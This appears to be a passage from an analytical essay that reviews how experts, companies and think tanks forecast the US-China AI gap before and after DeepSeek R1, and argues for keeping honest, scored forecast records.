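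The political scientist Jeffrey Ding wrote the longest reply, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which lists seven assumptions that he thinks Anthropic has not justified. One is the date when transformative AI will arrive. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper is about 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is "always two years away from being two years away." The change is smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic says it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027.

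Ding's stronger objection is about how quickly a model is put to use once it exists. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, and found that armies and economies took decades to absorb them. Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the US, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing about half as much as American ones. If adoption is slow, a one-year lead matters less, and the side effects of export controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, matter more.

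A reader commented under the article that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Ding and Anthropic disagree mainly about this possibility. If AI can do the work of spreading AI, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, and Anthropic's urgency makes sense. R1's release is not evidence either way.

Anthropic claims that a Chinese developer with a model like Claude Mythos might have to share the software vulnerabilities it found with the government first, because Chinese rules require companies to report them. Ding calls this claim partly valid, since the rules are vague about whom they cover. It is a better argument about state power than Anthropic's general statement that the laboratories are under party control, because it specifies a mechanism.

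### Think tanks that stopped assuming an answer

A scenario writer who is unsure about China can describe several cases instead of choosing one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, does this with five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates.

The method began with 25 factors, which the team cut to nine yes-or-no questions. These allow 2^9 = 512 combinations, and the team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Three of the nine concern the assumptions that R1 put to the test:

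- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Has anyone published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 operations?
- Have both governments started very large projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage?

R1 came out while the Centre for Future Generations was working on the scenarios, from August 2024 to April 2025. The team probably drew up its original list of 25 factors before R1, because one of them was the result of the November 2024 US election. If so, it had already allowed for a lead of under a year, and it had less to revise because it had not committed itself.

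In the scenario "Big AI", China lags because it lacks hardware. In "Plateau", AI hits technical limits and talk of an arms race fades. In one ending of "Plateau", an American developer's open-weight model causes a wave of hacking, although Chinese companies released most of the leading open models in 2025 and 2026. The compute threshold for a powerful open-weight model also looks dated. V3, the base model for R1, took about a three-hundredth of that compute, so R1 would not have counted. A definition based on compute excludes models that are strong because their developers used compute efficiently.

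*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that Kritik Bakış reposted, uses China's intentions as one of its axes. At one end, Beijing races to the frontier and pays for huge training runs. At the other, it concentrates on deploying AI and occasionally produces a large model to signal progress and keep the US occupied with the frontier. This is a better starting point than the USCC's certainty that China was racing or Gwern's certainty that it wasn't. It is hard to apply, though, because an impressive Chinese model fits both ends. To tell them apart, observers would need to look at spending and at who gets the chips.

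Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written after R1, examines assumptions built into US AI policy. One policy it questions is the AI Diffusion Rule, whose caps on chip exports the firm thought might soon be obsolete.

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, from May 2026, calls R1 a "forcing event" that revealed a much narrower gap than people had believed. It attributes the surprise to governments and companies in both countries having little reason to disclose their progress. That is true of chips but less so of models. Anyone could try DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in 2024, and Eric Schmidt changed his mind after looking at them, but many people hadn't looked and so were surprised in January 2025.

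The table compares what three of these bodies assumed after R1.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag | US ahead, no figure given | Several months in 2026; 12–24 by 2028 if the US acts | More or less than a year, depending on the scenario |
| Openness | A Chinese way of winning users | A danger, and one that Chinese laboratories are abandoning | Varies |
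| Role of the Chinese state | Coordinates and pays | Controls the laboratories | Runs a large project in some scenarios |

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both thought the US was ahead or could be, and both still do. OpenAI has since added openness and the spread of models to the factors it considers important. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that China might take a commanding lead even if its AI only matched America's, because it could put more talent and money into military uses. The second scenario in *2028* rests on the same idea, so Anthropic mainly changed the date and the explanation.

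### Grading Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made enough definite predictions for others to grade. Nathan Delisle checked its figures in June 2025, a year after publication, and found the predicted growth in effective compute roughly right, with individual models up to a factor of three above or below the trend. His audit was about the speed of AI progress and hardly covered the assumptions about China.

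*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, March 2026) covers Aschenbrenner's whole essay. Harris credits him with getting most of the details on China right, including its 7-nanometre chips, electricity supply and espionage, but says he failed to foresee that China would innovate independently and that open models would do well near the frontier. Harris also counts the Communist Party's "waking up" as a success, which is generous, since Beijing's plans were still mostly about using AI.

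The first version of this grading covered the US–China race too briefly, though it is central to the essay. Harris added a section on it after a reader, huw, complained. In huw's view there was no arms race, since Chinese laboratories only distilled American models and nobody had caught the Chinese state stealing weights. Another commenter, Linch, replied that it was too early to expect evidence of spying. JoshYou thought the strength of Chinese companies counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour, but saw little sign of a Chinese push for scale and noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips.

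In June 2026 a forum user published *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), which rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as wrong is that open source would fade and secret algorithms would give the US a lasting advantage. Edison's evidence is that DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed models, at a fraction of the price.

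Edison considers this important because Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to guard their weights and methods like state secrets, so that America's larger stock of chips would become a lasting lead. Edison argues that if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy "buys time, not denial." Edison doesn't think distillation saves the prediction either, because an advantage is weak if competitors can copy it through a customer account.

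The main objection is that the prediction is correct if read narrowly, as a claim about the frontier, since every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index has been American and closed. Edison anticipated this reading and rejected it because the essay's policies depend on the broad one. A commenter, NickLaing, also argued that investors would not put so much money into the leading companies if they saw no lasting advantage. Edison replied that investors may be paying for the lead itself, whether or not others can copy the models later, but conceded that the margin for "clear miss" was not huge.

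Aschenbrenner's claim was milder than the scorecard's version of it. He wrote that open source would "have a much harder time competing", never that it would disappear. But in the British cyberattack tests, the best open models got closer to the closed ones in 2026. Open developers were finding it easier to compete, so "wrong" is a fair grade for the first two years.

Edison's evidence for the grade is weaker than it looks. The US government estimated that V4 was about eight months behind, which is outside Edison's range. Alibaba didn't publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, so its successor may not be an example of open source. Harris and Edison also didn't reach their verdicts independently, since both had Anthropic's model Claude do most of the research and Edison's post grew out of a comment on Harris's.

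Edison set out in advance what would change each grade, which few forecasters do. The grade on the open-source prediction returns to "open" if open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row, or if their strength turns out to depend largely on distillation and someone permanently blocks it. Neither had happened by December 2026, but both had become easier to imagine. At the pace of the previous year and a half, Chinese models would need about 18 months to reach the level of Claude Fable 5.2.

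### The dispute on LessWrong

LessWrong is a forum whose members try to reason well and often discuss the dangers of AI. In 2025 one of them posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, which listed predictions by well-known members. The poster argued that these members had confidently underestimated China and that almost nobody had admitted it.

One commenter separated three claims that the poster had combined. The first was that many people had wrongly thought Chinese AI was too far behind to matter. The second was that many had expected something like a secret Manhattan Project, and open models surprised them. R1 is evidence about both of these claims. The third, that it is pointless for the West to slow down because China won't follow, was only the poster's opinion.

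Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had attacked the USCC's recommendation, was on the list. He correctly objected that he had only pointed out a lack of evidence that China was in an AI race, not denied that it was. He also defended Gwern's view that Chinese science was good at following up other people's discoveries, since V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier. But he conceded that Gwern's claim that China had no interest or investment in an AI race had held up less well, and he thought DeepSeek had made the Chinese leadership more interested in AGI.

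The poster then asked what evidence would change Lovely's mind. Lovely proposed a dramatic step, such as pooling large amounts of compute in state-owned or state-contracted projects, and gave the Centralized Development Zone from *AI 2027* as an example. This test is usable but strict, since a state can race without pooling compute. China had not met it by December 2026.

The poster rejected Lovely's test, arguing that China had "obviously caught up", whatever one called it. This confuses a country's position with its intentions, since a fast follower can come close to the leader without racing. The poster also wrote that China was now in the lead, which no broad measure supported in 2025.

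Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the race to build AGI, had said on a podcast in 2023 that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. He later defended this by saying that only American companies were driving the race at the time and that others had since joined. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and gets blamed in 2008. That would be a fair defence of a statement about the present, but a claim about risk is about what may happen later, and a listener in 2023 would have taken him to mean that China could be ignored for some time.

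Leahy added that the world had become worse over the previous two years and that his later interviews reflected this. The poster demanded a plain admission of error, didn't get one, and declared that Leahy had not updated. Another member replied that he obviously had. Leahy had changed his view of the world without saying that his old statement was a mistake, and the two members disagreed about whether that counted as updating.

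Some members thought there was little to correct. One recalled the old prediction that China would not be the first to build dangerous AI, because it lacked compute and its leaders valued stability, and thought both premises were still true. Another recalled that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3. A correct forecast would have sounded like a guess that some unknown laboratory would do something impressive, which is vaguer than careful forecasters like to be. That is a reasonable excuse for not naming DeepSeek, but not for being sure that no such laboratory would appear.

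### From dismissal to parity

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes how estimates of the American lead shrank. In late 2022, some experts put it at three years or more. After R1, people spoke of months, and in July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which discloses that Alibaba owns it.

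That last revision went too far. Kimi K3 trailed the American models by only weeks on an index that favoured its strengths, but by four to five months on Epoch AI's broader one. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had written that China had caught up, told Chow, "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

In May 2024, Schmidt estimated the US lead over China at two to three years, which was 10 to 22 months too long. A claim of parity in July 2026 was off by about five months. That is a smaller error, but it was most of the actual gap, and during those months only one side has access to a model like Claude Mythos.

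Usage figures can support the same exaggeration. OpenAI's *DeepSeek at 1* reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% to nearly 30% of weekly activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. But a commentary on Tufts University's website uses a study by OpenRouter to argue that closed models kept about 75% of the market after R1 and that Chinese models mostly took customers from other open models. If all open models had about a quarter of the market, the 30% must come from an exceptional week, and OpenAI does describe it as a peak.

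Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, revised his view more cautiously in January 2026. World Socialist Web Site (2026) quotes him as saying that "unlike a year ago" China had a competitive open-source model, and increasingly several. The evidence supports "competitive", but his timing is slightly off, since V3 was already out a year earlier. The claim is also convenient for Microsoft, and Smith complained in the same interview that state subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American prices.

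### What an honest record would contain

Schmidt's change of mind in November 2024 came closest to a proper correction. He went too far, but it is clear what he had believed and why he stopped believing it.

A fair record of these forecasts would start with the original wording and date, because later summaries tend to make claims stronger or weaker. Summaries changed Aschenbrenner's "much harder time" to "fades" and reported Lovely's lack of evidence as a denial. The record would also list claims about lag, openness and the state separately, so that being right about one did not hide a forecaster's mistakes about the others. It would specify the measure of lag in advance, because someone who chooses between Epoch's index and a vote on web pages after seeing the results can find almost any lag between one and eight months.

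Most of these forecasts also lack a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, a penalty that is lower for better forecasts:

penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In a hypothetical example, one person gave a 20% chance of a Chinese model roughly matching o1 by the end of January 2025, and another gave 2%. After R1, the first has a penalty of 0.64 and the second 0.96. Leahy's phrase "no appreciable risk" could mean either probability, so nobody can say how wrong he was.

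The score needs many forecasts, since even a careful forecaster can be surprised once. It also works only if people record the forecasts that came true and those where nothing happened. The LessWrong list consisted mostly of failed forecasts, chosen after R1 by someone who wanted to make a point, and a list of Aschenbrenner's successes would have been just as easy to compile.

Companies should also disclose what they stand to gain from their claims about China. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever published a list of its earlier statements about China with a judgment on whether each was right. Anthropic could start with its claim of a 12-to-24-month lead, by specifying which index it will use in 2028 and what lag would show that its explanation was wrong.
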